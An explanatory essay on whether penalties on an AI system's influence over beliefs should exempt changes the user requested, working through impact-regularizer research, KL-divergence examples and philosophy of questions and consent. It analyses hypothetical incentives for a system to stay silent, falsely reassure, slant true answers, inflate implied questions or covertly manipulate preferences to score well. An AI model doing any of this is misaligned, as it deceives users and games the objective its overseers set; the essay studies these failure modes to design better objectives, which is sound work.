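# Should AI influence penalties exempt belief changes the user asked for?

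## Why a penalty on changing beliefs also punishes answers

An influence penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that lowers its score more the more it changes people's beliefs or preferences. AI safety researchers have proposed such penalties because changing what people think can help a system achieve some other goal, and an ordinary objective does not penalize this. But people also ask AI systems questions in order to learn something, which changes their beliefs, so a penalty on every belief change also penalizes answering them. A natural fix is a request exemption, which removes or lowers the penalty for belief changes the user asked for. Whether this is a good fix depends on how such penalties work, and they developed from earlier research on robots and breakable objects.

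### Penalties on side effects

In reinforcement learning, a system learns whatever behaviour scores highly on a reward function written by its designer, who usually rewards the task and leaves out the rest of the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave what became the standard example: a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change the system causes that is not part of its stated objective. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything else in a room that the robot might disturb. The paper therefore suggested penalising change to the environment in general, so that the robot could still do its job but would prefer ways of doing it that disturb little else.

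Most later proposals fit a formula that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, set out:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is the situation the penalty compares against, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and λ is a weight the designer picks.

The behaviour a penalty encourages depends heavily on the baseline it measures change against. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy sushi restaurant to show the problem with taking the world as it stood when the system started. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the world can never return to its starting state, so a robot under this penalty takes the dish off the belt, although its task is only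 to walk to another square. Comparing with what would have happened had the robot done nothing removes that incentive, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too, but it creates a different one. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt will collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the do-nothing world and an intact vase keeps counting as a deviation. The paper therefore compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) returns to running the do-nothing policy from the start, because under the step-by-step comparison a robot that has opened a door has no reason to close it before the wind knocks over a vase inside.

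Some tasks require changing things. Krakovna and colleagues contrast breaking a vase by walking through it with breaking eggs to make an omelette, which no robot can avoid. Their formula makes no exception for the eggs and penalizes breaking them in full. The designer relies on the reward for an omelette being large enough to outweigh the penalty, and on the gain from walking through a vase being too small to do so. Answering a question likewise requires changing what the user believes, so whether the system answers depends on whether the reward outweighs the penalty.

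The penalty weight λ is hard to set because harmful side effects get through if it is too small, and the system does nothing if it is too large. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered starting with a very large weight and lowering it until the system does something useful. They pointed out that a designer might lower it a million times while the system still does nothing, then skip the safe values and reach a dangerous one on the next step.

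### From vases to beliefs

Researchers have also applied the idea beyond physical objects, to recommender systems. A recommender that maximises engagement over a long period has an incentive to shift users' preferences towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on simulated users with a penalty for such shifts. They measured the shifts from two baselines: users' initial preferences, and the preferences users would develop if the recommender picked items at random. Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 for engagement and pushed users towards similar preferences. With it, engagement fell to 5.28 and preferences stayed much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though it is about 30 per cent. They also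 warn that a penalty measured only from initial preferences would produce a system that tries to keep people as they are. Their simulated users ask no questions, so the experiments don't test whether the penalty would also punish answers.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extended this idea to beliefs. Actions change beliefs even when nobody speaks. If someone changes your password, for example, you no longer know how to get into your account. In a talk later that year, McIlraith (2023) argued that such effects may be more dangerous than broken objects, because people can see physical damage and respond to it but can't inspect each other's beliefs, and that a false belief behind a military decision could be catastrophic.

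Klassen and colleagues define an epistemic effect as a change that a sequence of actions causes in the knowledge or beliefs of agents, where knowledge has to be true. It is an epistemic *side* effect when it is "not explicitly specified as part of the actor's objective". They distinguish three kinds:

- **False beliefs.** A system can create these by stating something untrue, by acting in a way that observers misread, or by changing the world covertly so that old beliefs go out of date.
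- **Ignorance.** A robot that moves objects to unknown places leaves people not knowing where they are.
- **Harmful true beliefs.** Bob thinks the mall is closed, and also thinks that it would be safe to visit if it were open. There is a pandemic. His assistant tells him, truthfully, that the mall is open, and he goes and catches the disease.

Taken literally, this definition already exempts belief changes that the objective explicitly specifies. If the objective is that a person should learn where the scissors are, then their learning it is not a side effect, however much their belief changes. Klassen and colleagues do not develop this point, and they decline to define formally what counts as explicit specification, but they observe that standard reward functions depend on the state of the environment and not on beliefs. An ordinary reward function therefore specifies no belief change, so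 every answer the system gives counts as a side effect unless someone writes the user's request into the objective.

### The kitchen experiments

The method that Klassen and colleagues tested does not measure how far beliefs move. It prices a belief change by what the change costs the person who holds the belief. A robot acts first and a human acts after it. The robot earns its normal reward r at each step, and on its last step it also receives a bonus for leaving the human well placed:

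last-step reward = α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s)]

V(h, s) is the total reward the human can expect, given the state s of the kitchen and the history h of what the human has observed. It depends on both because people act on what they have seen, but the actual state determines the results. The robot lacks exact information about what the human wants, so it averages over the possibilities (the E in the formula). The α's are the weights on the robot's own task and the human's prospects, set to 1 and 4.01 in the experiments. The discount on later rewards, γ, was 1. In a variant, the bonus is capped at what the human could have expected at the start, so the robot avoids harm but gains nothing by improving the human's prospects.

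The kitchen has two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. The robot cooks a meal and sees everything. The human cannot see inside closed cupboards and did not watch the robot work. Whoever takes an action loses one point. Klassen and colleagues compared their robot with two others. One had an unmodified reward, and the other considered the human but assumed the human could see everything. The table gives the human's extra reward, which is zero or negative; −∞ means the human never finished the task.

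| Experiment | The human's situation | Their method | Unmodified reward | Assumes human sees all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Needs dishes, will check both cupboards | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| B | Needs utensils, will check both cupboards | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | Needs dishes, will check only one cupboard | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| D | Floor is wet, and only a sign shows it | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| E | Expired food sits in a cupboard | 0 | −8 | −8 |

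In A, B and C, the unmodified robot put everything in the corner cupboard, which was quickest. The robot that assumed a fully informed human put everything in the other cupboard, which would have saved such a human some steps. The robot using the new method returned each item to the place where the human expected it, losing four points by doing so. In D, it walked around the warning sign, while the other two knocked the sign over and the human slipped. In E, it closed a cupboard door. If the door had stayed open, the human would have seen the food, eaten it without noticing that it had expired, and fallen ill.

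Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human behaviours by hand, so the column of zeros is a proof of concept and gives little evidence about real people. Experiment E is also an odd success, because the robot protects the human by hiding a true fact. A person would just say that the food was off, but the robot has no action for telling the human anything, only actions such as moving, opening, closing and cooking.

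Klassen and colleagues admit that their method is poorly suited to a human who mainly wants to find something out. It represents beliefs only through what the human goes on to do and how well that turns out. An earlier workshop version, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, identifies this difficulty in tasks with "purely epistemic goals", such as learning where an object is. Because beliefs count only through their effects, the robot also has no direct incentive to avoid causing a false belief that happens to do the human no harm.

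In a follow-up paper, *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith addressed this by representing beliefs explicitly and having a planning program favour plans that leave other agents with true beliefs. In the largest test problem, this lengthened the plan from 7 actions to 32. The preference did not depend on which beliefs anyone had asked about, so it pushes a system to volunteer information roughly as indiscriminately as a penalty on belief change pushes it to stay silent.

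### Ana's two medicines

In a hypothetical example, a user named Ana takes two medicines and asks an AI system whether they interact. She thinks the probability is 0.10. They do interact, and a true answer would raise her probability to 0.95. The baseline is what she would believe if the system stayed silent, which is 0.10.

To turn this into a penalty the designer needs a measure of belief change. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new belief from the old. For each possibility, multiply its new probability by the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old, then add up the results:

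0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.90) = 2.139 − 0.145 ≈ 1.99 nats

A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits. The divergence measure also has a history in psychology. *Novelty or Surprise?* explains Itti and Baldi's theory, in which the amount of surprise is the divergence between an observer's beliefs before and after new data.

Suppose a true answer earns a task reward of 1 and λ is also 1. Answering Ana scores 1 − 1.99 = −0.99. Staying silent scores 0, because it earns no reward and changes no beliefs, so the system stays silent. If belief changes the user requested are exempt, the penalty on this change disappears, answering scores 1, and the system answers her.

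The silence depends on the settings. Any λ below about 0.50 would make answering worthwhile, as would a different measure of belief change. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes an automated system for scientific discovery, replaced KL divergence with the plain change in average belief because the plain change was easier to interpret. Ana's belief changes by 0.85 on that scale, and answering would score 0.15.

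Tuning does not remove the difficulty, because the penalty depends only on the size of a change. If the system, unprompted, persuaded Ana to trust some brand of vitamins and moved that belief from 0.10 to 0.95, the penalty would again be 1.99 nats. Lowering λ enough to permit the answer reduces the penalty for this persuasion by the same proportion. Raising the reward for answers has a similar problem, because a larger reward also outweighs larger penalties for side effects along the way.

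The size of the penalty is also perverse, because it grows with how badly mistaken the user is. Had Ana started undecided, at 0.50, the penalty for the same answer would have been 0.49 nats, and the system would have given it. Had she started at 0.01, the penalty would have been 4.18 nats. For a user who is certain of a falsehood, the KL divergence is infinite. A false reassurance that lowered Ana's probability from 0.10 to 0.02 would incur a penalty of only 0.05 nats, so if the task reward did not check for truth, the system would score highest by telling her what she already believed. Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem in a chemical plant, where a penalty based on the mass of the waste treats oxygen like poison.

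The problems with baselines also apply to penalties on belief change. A penalty measured from Ana's starting belief would also grow if her pharmacist told her about the interaction, so the system would have a reason to keep her from finding out. If the penalty were instead measured continuously against what she would believe had the system said nothing, the system could collect the reward for answering and then reduce the penalty by talking her out of what she had just learned.

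This all assumes that the system can predict how far Ana's belief will move. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of 1,035 conversations between people and AI systems, found that language models' predictions of belief change were systematically miscalibrated and correlated only moderately with the real changes, at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. With an exemption, the system would not need to predict the change in the belief Ana asked about, but it would still need to predict changes in other beliefs that the answer affects. Another way to avoid the problem is to penalise the incentive to influence people instead of the influence itself.

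Armstrong and Levinstein had already proposed a similar exemption. They measure impact against a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on, so any coherent message counts as a large impact, if only because it reveals that the AI is running. They proposed leaving the message's content out of the penalty by comparing worlds in which the same message went out. This is broader than a request exemption because it covers anything the AI sends, even if nobody asked for it. It closes off the AI's other routes of influence and confines the risk to the message, which they say "can still be very dangerous".

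## What a question does and does not exempt

Armstrong and Levinstein left the whole content of the AI's message out of their penalty. A request exemption has to be narrower, because it is justified by the user's having asked, and people ask about specific things. When Ana asks whether her two medicines interact, she is not asking which vitamins to buy. The designer therefore needs a rule for deciding, given a request and a reply, which part of the belief change the user requested. One workable rule exempts any change in the requester's beliefs about which answer to their question is true. Every other change the reply causes, in the requester or anyone else, still counts.

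This definition needs an account of which answers belong to a question, and logicians and linguists have worked on that since the 1950s.

### Questions as divisions of possibilities

*Questions* (Groenendijk and Stokhof, 2010), a handbook chapter on the logic of questions, contrasts asking "Will Mary come tonight?" with asking someone to open a door. Opening the door changes the world, whereas the question calls for a change in the speaker's information. On this account, a question is already a request for a change of belief, which is the intuition behind the exemption.

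To specify which change, they start from three principles that the philosopher C. L. Hamblin put forward in 1958. The first is that an answer is a statement. The second is that the possible answers are mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. The third is that knowing what a question means is knowing what counts as an answer to it. Together these principles make a question a partition of the ways the world might be into cells that do not overlap, one for each complete answer.

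*Information structure in discourse* (Roberts, 2012) gives an example in which Alice and Grace are the only people Mary could have invited, and someone asks whom she invited. The question divides the possibilities into four cells: both, only Alice, only Grace, and nobody. A complete answer picks out one cell. A partial answer rules out at least one, as "Mary didn't invite Grace" does. A remark about the cake Mary served rules out none. Roberts calls an assertion a non-sequitur if it does not bear on the question under discussion, and treats making one as a lapse of cooperation.

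*Question meaning = resolution conditions* distinguishes partition theories from rival answer-set theories, on which the meaning of a question is a set of basic answers. Groenendijk and Stokhof themselves concede that "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" is awkward for the partition view, because several answers may be equally good. Ana's question doesn't raise this problem, because it has only two cells, one in which the medicines interact and one in which they don't.

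### Splitting the belief change

A partition gives the designer a way to separate the belief change Ana requested from the rest. The method below is an illustration and not a published proposal. It uses the chain rule for KL divergence, a standard theorem that *Lecture-19*, a set of lecture notes on divergence, states and proves. Applied to beliefs, the rule is:

total change = change over the answers to the question + expected change in other beliefs given each answer

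In symbols, let X be the true answer to the question and Y everything else the person has beliefs about. P stands for the new beliefs and Q for the old ones:

D(P(X,Y) ‖ Q(X,Y)) = D(P(X) ‖ Q(X)) + Σₓ P(x) · D(P(Y|x) ‖ Q(Y|x))

The exemption removes the change in the answers' probabilities, D(P(X) ‖ Q(X)), from the penalty. The remainder is how far the person's other beliefs have moved, conditional on each answer being true, averaged over the answers using their new probabilities as weights.

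Suppose the system tells Ana that her medicines interact and adds, unasked, that a certain brand of vitamins is excellent. As before, her belief in the interaction rises from 0.10 to 0.95, a change of 1.99 nats. Her belief in the brand rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The quality of the vitamins has nothing to do with the interaction, so this belief moves equally far on either answer, and the remainder is simply:

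0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats

The total is 2.36 nats, of which 1.99 are exempt and 0.37 count towards the penalty. With a task reward of 1 and λ at 1, only answering the question scores 1, and answering it while promoting the vitamins scores 0.63. The system therefore answers without promoting the vitamins, unless promoting them adds more than 0.37 to its reward.

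### Beliefs that follow from the answer

The answer will also change beliefs that Ana did not ask about. Suppose she thought there was a 0.8 chance that she would need a new prescription if the medicines interacted, and a 0.05 chance if they did not. Her overall probability of needing one was 0.125 before the answer and is about 0.76 afterwards. The remainder is still zero, because she has only learned which answer is true, and her beliefs about the prescription *given each answer* have not changed.

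This pattern of updating is called Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey. A person assigns new probabilities to the cells of a partition, then uses the old conditional probabilities to update all their other beliefs. According to Diaconis and Zabell's *Updating Subjective Probability*, the rule applies when the person judges that the probabilities conditional on each cell have not changed. Exempting these changes seems right, since people usually ask questions to draw conclusions from the answers. The changes are also limited in size. *Lecture-19* proves a data processing inequality, which implies that a belief that moves only because of the answer cannot move further than the beliefs about the answer did. Ana's belief about the prescription moves 1.07 nats, compared with 1.99 nats for her belief about the interaction.

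The designer could have chosen the other order, though, because the chain rule holds either way. The online notes *Kullback-Leibler Divergence* recommend decomposing a joint quantity in both orders as a technique for proofs. Taking the prescription first would put 1.07 of the 1.99 nats into the penalty and exempt only the rest. That version would most strongly discourage a system from giving the answers that matter most.

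The exemption also covers harmful consequences. Suppose Bob, who caught the disease at the mall, had asked his assistant whether the mall was open. The true answer would have sent him there without changing his belief that the mall is safe if it is open, so the rule, taken literally, exempts the whole effect. A warning about the pandemic would have kept him at home, but it would have changed that conditional belief, and the change would have counted towards the penalty.

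The rule is also harder to apply to real people than to Ana. Klassen and colleagues note that formal models of belief can require strong assumptions about reasoning, but people fail to draw inferences, hold conflicting beliefs and forget things. If Ana hears about the interaction and concludes that her doctor is careless, the penalty depends on whether she would already have thought this if she had supposed that the medicines interacted, and she may never have considered it.

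### From direct questions to "convince me"

Read literally, a direct question covers only its own answers. Ana asked whether the medicines interact, not how severe an interaction would be. Suppose she thought an interaction would have a 0.3 chance of being severe, and the system's reply raises this to 0.9. Given that the medicines interact, the change is 0.79 nats. Weighting it by her new probability of an interaction, 0.95, gives a remainder of 0.75 nats. Most people would want to know about the severity, and a pharmacist who said only "yes" would be doing a poor job.

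We can't tell from grammar alone how far a request extends, or even whether there is one. Groenendijk and Stokhof give "Please, tell me why there is something rather than nothing" as an example of a question asked without an interrogative sentence. Rhetorical questions are interrogative but don't seek an answer, and "What shall we have for dinner tonight?" typically invites suggestions. Groenendijk and Stokhof also suggest that asking a question may differ from asking someone to answer it. A user who types "I wonder whether I should leave my job" has raised a question, but may only want to think aloud.

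If the exemption also covered implied questions, the system could tell Ana how severe the interaction is and mention the pandemic to Bob without penalty. Roberts argues that the questions organising a conversation are often implicit, and that people's practical goals largely determine which ones they take up. Ana presumably wants to know whether she can safely take her pills, and Bob whether to go to the mall.

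The system has to guess the implied question, and people's guesses vary. *What are you talking about?* (Schäfer, Lemke and colleagues, 2023) uses crowdsourced questions to estimate which question the sentence "Susie lifts the lid of the abandoned teapot" might answer. "What is happening?" accounts for 48 per cent of the distribution, "What does Susie do?" for 21 per cent and "What does Susie lift the lid of?" for 8 per cent. Interpreting a user's request is a different task, and context will often help, but the system also has an incentive to guess broadly, since a broader question exempts more. A designer could reduce the penalty only in proportion to how likely the implied question is. If there were a 60 per cent chance that Ana wanted to know about severity, the 0.75 nats would fall to 0.30. Someone other than the system would need to estimate that chance, because the system would gain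 by inflating it.

A user can request warnings in advance with a standing instruction such as "always warn me about interactions". The instruction applies to each new prescription, so the user can have requested a warning without asking about that particular prescription. In Roberts's model, a question under discussion stays on a stack until the participants answer it or find that they can't. A standing instruction, by contrast, still applies after each answer.

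Such an instruction also makes silence informative. Suppose the system warns Ana of 95 in every 100 real interactions and never gives a false alarm. If she thinks a new pair of medicines has a 0.10 chance of interacting and no warning comes, she can lower that to about 0.006. A baseline of what she would believe had the system stayed silent therefore already includes the system's influence. Standing instructions can also become outdated. Ana may have given hers two years ago, with blood pressure tablets in mind, and then forgotten it. An expiry date would help, as would applying the instruction only to the kind of risk it names.

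Open-ended requests are much harder to limit. If Ana says "Tell me about my medicines and which vitamins to take", the quality of the brand becomes part of what she asked. The total change is still 2.36 nats, but now all of it is exempt. In general, dividing the possibilities more finely can shrink the remainder but never enlarge it, because no term in the chain rule can be negative. The extreme case is what Roberts calls the Big Question, "What is the way things are?", whose cells are single possible worlds. If a user asked it, there would be no remainder, and the system could say anything without penalty.

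Few people ask the Big Question, but "tell me about immigration" covers wages, crime, asylum law and much else, and leaves the system to decide which to dwell on. For Roberts, one question entails another if answering the first also gives a complete answer to the second, so "What do you like?" entails "What food do you like?". In that logical sense, someone who asks about immigration has asked about every aspect of it, but they may not have wanted their mind changed on each one. A designer could cap the exemption for broad requests, or have the system offer a short outline and let the user ask about particular parts. With an outline, each request would be narrower, but the system would still choose what the outline included.

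A request for persuasion, such as "convince me to give up smoking", is narrower than a question in one respect, because it names a single conclusion. The exemption covers belief changes towards that conclusion but not away from it. The user has asked for a one-sided case, so one-sidedness alone is no reason to deny the exemption. Whether such a request amounts to valid consent is a separate question.

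The split handles persuasion badly, however, because arguments work by changing beliefs other than the conclusion, such as what smoking does to the arteries or how much it costs in a year. Much of that change persists when the conclusion is held fixed, so it falls into the remainder. The system would therefore do best to persuade by bare assertion or emotional pressure, which add less to the remainder than reasons do. Explanations have the same problem. *Whether* Ana's medicines interact and *why* they do are different questions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses why-questions as a separate category. Under the literal rule, the system would tell her that they interact but not why.

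A useful exemption would therefore need to cover relevant reasons as well as conclusions. Roberts's account of relevance suggests a test. If someone asks what kinds of seafood John will eat, it is relevant to ask whether he is allergic to clams, because a "yes" would mean he doesn't eat them. By the same test, the effect of smoking on the arteries is relevant to giving up smoking. A remark that some brand of vitamins is excellent is not relevant, but the system could make it so by claiming that the vitamins ease withdrawal. The test would therefore also need to require that the reasons be true.

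### Whose request counts

For Groenendijk and Stokhof, the requested change is to the speaker's own information, so a natural rule is that a request exempts only changes to the requester's own beliefs. Suppose the operator, the company that deploys Ana's assistant, instructs it to recommend the company's vitamins to every customer. The operator has requested a change in Ana's beliefs, but Ana has not, so the 0.37 nats still count.

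The literal definition from Klassen and colleagues gives the opposite result, because an operator who writes "customers should trust our vitamins" into the objective has explicitly specified the change. A rule that exempted every specified change would let whoever writes the objective exempt anything they liked. The exemption therefore has to apply only to changes the user requested, and the penalty has to depend on whose beliefs are changing. This is possible in principle, since Klassen and colleagues' work on planning describes a preference that Bob should know an object's new location and that Alice should not.

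Employers sometimes have good reasons to inform people who have not asked, for example about fire exits. The system can still do this without an exemption, because the reward for the task can outweigh the penalty, as it did for the eggs in the omelette example. The same applies to relatives. If Ana's son asks whether her medicines interact, the exemption covers what he learns, but it does not cover what Ana comes to believe if he asks the system to persuade her to take them.

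The exemption's scope is less clear when a conversation includes several people. Roberts holds that an answer adds to what the participants jointly take for granted (the common ground), rather than informing only the asker. On that view, when Ana asks her question in a family group chat and her sister joins the discussion, the exemption should cover them both. A rule that exempted only the asker would penalise the system for answering where others can read the reply. But Klassen and colleagues point out that realistic settings involve many people whose objectives may conflict, and they mention a surprise birthday party as a case where a true belief can be unwelcome. If a guest asks in the group chat when the party starts, and the person whose birthday it is can read the reply, treating everyone in the chat as having asked would wrongly exempt the system for spoiling the surprise.

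### False and slanted answers

Whether a change is exempt does not depend on whether the new belief is true. If the system falsely reassures Ana and lowers her probability of an interaction from 0.10 to 0.02, the change is exempt because it concerns the answers to her question. If the medicines did not interact and the system told her that they did, the resulting change of 1.99 nats would be exempt too. An ordinary influence penalty would at least have counted these changes, so the exemption removes protection from the beliefs that users care about enough to ask.

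One response is to exempt only true answers. Groenendijk and Stokhof's chapter supports the view that someone who asks a question wants a true answer. They criticise an analysis by the philosopher Daniel Vanderveken on which someone who asks "Is it raining?" requests that the hearer either assert or deny that it is. That would let the hearer choose either reply, true or not. "What we want is not merely some claim, but the truth", they object, and they amend the request so that the hearer should assert that it is raining if it is and deny it if it is not. *Semantics of Questions* notes that a direct answer need not be true, which is compatible with their view because a false reply can answer the question without being what the asker wanted. The exemption should depend on what the asker wanted, but the designer can enforce this only where someone can check the truth.

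Checking for truth would not catch a slanted answer. If Mary invited both Alice and Grace, "she invited Alice" is true, but a listener who takes it as the full list will conclude that Grace wasn't invited. Questions with several good answers leave more room for slant. A system that knows five shops selling Italian newspapers can name the one whose owner pays for the mention, and its answer will be true and relevant. Penalising anything beyond the minimum answer could make this worse. *Semantics of Questions* describes a reading of "Who likes Mary?" on which the asker wants at least one name, and a reply that gives more information than that is no longer a direct answer. By that standard, naming only the shop that pays is sufficient, and adding the other four would go beyond a direct answer.

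### Comparing with a neutral answer

A rival rule still applies the penalty to all beliefs but changes the baseline. It penalises only the difference between what the user believes after the system's reply and what they would have believed after a neutral answer to the same question. This rule is also an illustration, and it is not strictly an exemption, although a neutral answer incurs no penalty. The table gives the penalised change in nats, assuming that a neutral answer would leave Ana at 0.95 on the interaction and 0.5 on the vitamin brand. In the last row, she has asked only about vitamins, and the figures count only the change in her belief about the brand.

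| System's reply | No exemption | Chain-rule split | Neutral-answer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 1.99 | 0 | 0 |
| True answer and praise for the brand | 2.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| False reassurance | 0.05 | 0 | 2.84 |
| No reply | 0 | 0 | 2.38 |
| Praise for the brand, after "tell me about vitamins" | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |

The neutral-answer baseline handles false reassurance much better, raising its penalty from nearly zero to the largest in the table. It also penalises brand praise that a broad question would otherwise exempt, because a neutral overview of vitamins would not have included it. If a neutral answer would mention the severity of an interaction or explain its cause, the system can do so without penalty. However, the baseline penalises exaggeration only slightly. Leaving Ana at 0.999 when a neutral answer would have left her at 0.95 adds only 0.05 nats.

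The penalty now applies to silence, because silence leaves Ana worse informed than a neutral answer would. That is welcome in her case, but the same rule would penalise a system for refusing to explain how to make a poison, unless the designer defines the neutral answer to such a question as a refusal.

This depends on a neutral answer that the designer can trust. A drug reference could supply one for Ana, but it is hard to say what would count as neutral for "Should I leave my job?" or a disputed political question. "Convince me" needs a different comparison, because the user didn't ask for a balanced reply. The designer might use an honest case for the conclusion instead, but would then have to decide how forceful that case may be. The system must also predict what the user would believe after its own reply and after a neutral answer the user never reads, and language models already predict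 belief change poorly.

Mistakes in the neutral answer carry over to the system. If an out-of-date reference denied the interaction and would have left Ana at 0.05, the true answer would incur a penalty of 2.65 nats, and the system would score best by repeating the error. A system that knows more than its reference would therefore have a reason to hide what it knows. And if a trustworthy neutral answer did exist for every question, the system could just pass it on. A more realistic approach is to have people write neutral answers to a sample of questions and to train or test the system on those, in the hope that it behaves the same way on unchecked questions.

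## Whether asking amounts to consent

A rule such as the chain-rule split can determine how much a request covers, but not why a request should excuse anything. There are two main arguments that it does. The first is that the request is consent, so Ana can't complain when the system changes her belief. The second is that the request is part of Ana's own inquiry, in which she used the system to learn something. People easily confuse these arguments, but they support different exemptions and fail in different cases.

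### The argument from consent

With its premises spelled out, the consent argument runs:

1. A person has a complaint against anyone who sets out to change her beliefs without her permission.
2. A competent adult can waive such a complaint by giving informed and voluntary consent.
3. Asking a question is consent to a change in one's beliefs about the answer.
4. So the user has no complaint about the change she requested, and the system should not incur a penalty for it.

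Premise 2 comes from medical ethics and is the least controversial. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* explains that competent adults can consent to acts that would otherwise violate their rights, which is why an operation the patient has agreed to is not an assault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the usual conditions: the person must be able to make the decision, have enough information, and agree voluntarily. Consent also covers an act only "under a certain description", so a man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for any other purpose.

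Premise 1 is much more doubtful. If a colleague mentions that it will rain this afternoon, she changes your belief without permission, and you have no complaint. Most people also accept public health advertising that nobody asked them about. Where people have no complaint, consent has nothing to waive. But a narrower version of the premise is more plausible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent, an intervention calls for more robust consent when it is riskier, when it touches on controversial values, and when the practitioner is "conflicted and unsupervised". An AI system that scores higher by changing people's beliefs, in private conversations with millions of them, is both conflicted and hard to supervise. People could reasonably object to unrequested influence from such a system while accepting it from a colleague.

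If the need for consent comes in degrees, the exemption probably should too. A user who asks for the capital of Peru needs to know almost nothing about the system for her request to count as consent, but one who asks whether to stop taking an antipsychotic drug needs to know a good deal about the system and be well enough to use that information.

The information condition raises a puzzle because Ana can't know the answer before she asks, so she can't have agreed in advance to believe that her medicines interact. She can know who will answer, on what basis, and in whose interest. She therefore consents to a source and a method, and through them to whatever conclusion the method produces. Similarly, a patient who agrees to a biopsy doesn't know what it will find, and volunteers in an early drug trial can give informed consent although nobody yet knows the side effects. Bromwich and Millum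 (2013) hold that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything the other party ought to disclose. Other philosophers hold that it can be valid despite poor understanding if the person knows that her understanding is poor. People who ask questions usually know this.

It follows that Ana's consent does not cover a false reassurance, which the chain-rule split had exempted. She agreed to have the system report what it has good grounds to believe, and making something up is a different method. Her consent is also defective if a vitamin company runs the assistant and she thinks it is independent, at least where the answer touches on vitamins. Very broad requests also look like weaker consent than narrow ones. Bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving a doctor general permission to do whatever seems best, and prefer them to agree to particular steps as they come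 up. "Tell me about immigration" is closer to the general permission.

A less welcome consequence of the consent argument is that if the system offers to explain which vitamins are best and Ana says yes, the explanation is exempt just as if she had asked for it unprompted. Some legal rules depend on who raised a subject first, but consent doesn't, because a patient can consent to an examination that the doctor suggested.

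### The argument from inquiry

The other argument denies that there is anything to excuse:

1. When a person sets out to learn something and changes her mind as a result, the change is her own doing.
2. It is still her own doing if she uses a tool or another person as the means.
3. A user who asks an AI system a question is using it as a means to learn the answer.
4. So the change is the user's doing, and the system should not incur a penalty for it.

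Nobody worries that a dictionary has influenced the reader who looks up a word in it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, defend a related view. They use "preferences" loosely, to include beliefs, and note that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them, because the dislike rules out so many dishes. People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Ashton and Franklin call preference-change preferences. Most people like self-development, meaning voluntary or self-initiated change through gathering knowledge or experience. Manipulation occurs when an outside party deliberately changes someone's preferences without their permission.

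On this view, the penalties that Carroll and colleagues tested on recommenders are incomplete, because they measure how far a user has shifted but not whether the user wanted to shift. A recommender that gradually taught the mushroom-hater to enjoy mushrooms would be penalised even though the change benefited him. Ashton and Franklin would have the system predict how a recommendation will change the user and ask permission before showing it. A user who asks a direct question has already said which belief she wants to settle, so part of this step is unnecessary. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system might get around the safeguard by changing the preferences that people consult when they give permission.

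The term "preference-change preferences" comes from an earlier paper by Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), which accepts learning and deliberate work on one's own character but not manipulation or induced addiction. It justifies this distinction using Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), which defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. To decide for herself, a person must endorse her values, or be disposed to endorse them if she reflected, and her reflection must be independent. Covert influence destroys that independence. Colburn counts influence as covert only if the true explanation of a person's commitment has to stay hidden from her, because it would stop being the explanation if she knew it.

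He takes an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of an ice-cream advertisement during a film. People in the audience come to want ice cream and assume they want it because it is nice. If they found out about the frames, they would either think of another reason for wanting it or disown the desire. Either way, the frames alone would no longer explain what they sincerely prefer.

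Ana's new belief passes this test easily. The system told her that her medicines interact and cited a drug reference, and she can know that this is why she believes it and still believe it. If she came to believe in a vitamin because of praise its maker had secretly paid for, that belief would probably fail, because her trust in the praise would depend on her not knowing about the payment.

But the test is about openness, and asking plays no part in it. Ana's belief would also have passed if the system had volunteered the warning about the interaction, and a covertly slanted answer would fail even though she asked for an answer. Colburn's account therefore supports a request exemption less than its place in this argument suggests. Bruckner (2011) also criticizes the account in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, arguing that Colburn does not establish that anything is wrong with preferences formed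 by covert influence.

Premise 3 is the weakest step in the inquiry argument, because a dictionary has nothing to gain from what its readers conclude, while an AI system may score higher if its users conclude one thing rather than another. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes the philosopher Massimo Renzo's view that manipulators exploit their victims' reasoning for their own ends rather than switching it off. If he is right, Ana could ask her own question, weigh the answer carefully, draw her own conclusion, and still end up believing what someone else wanted her to believe.

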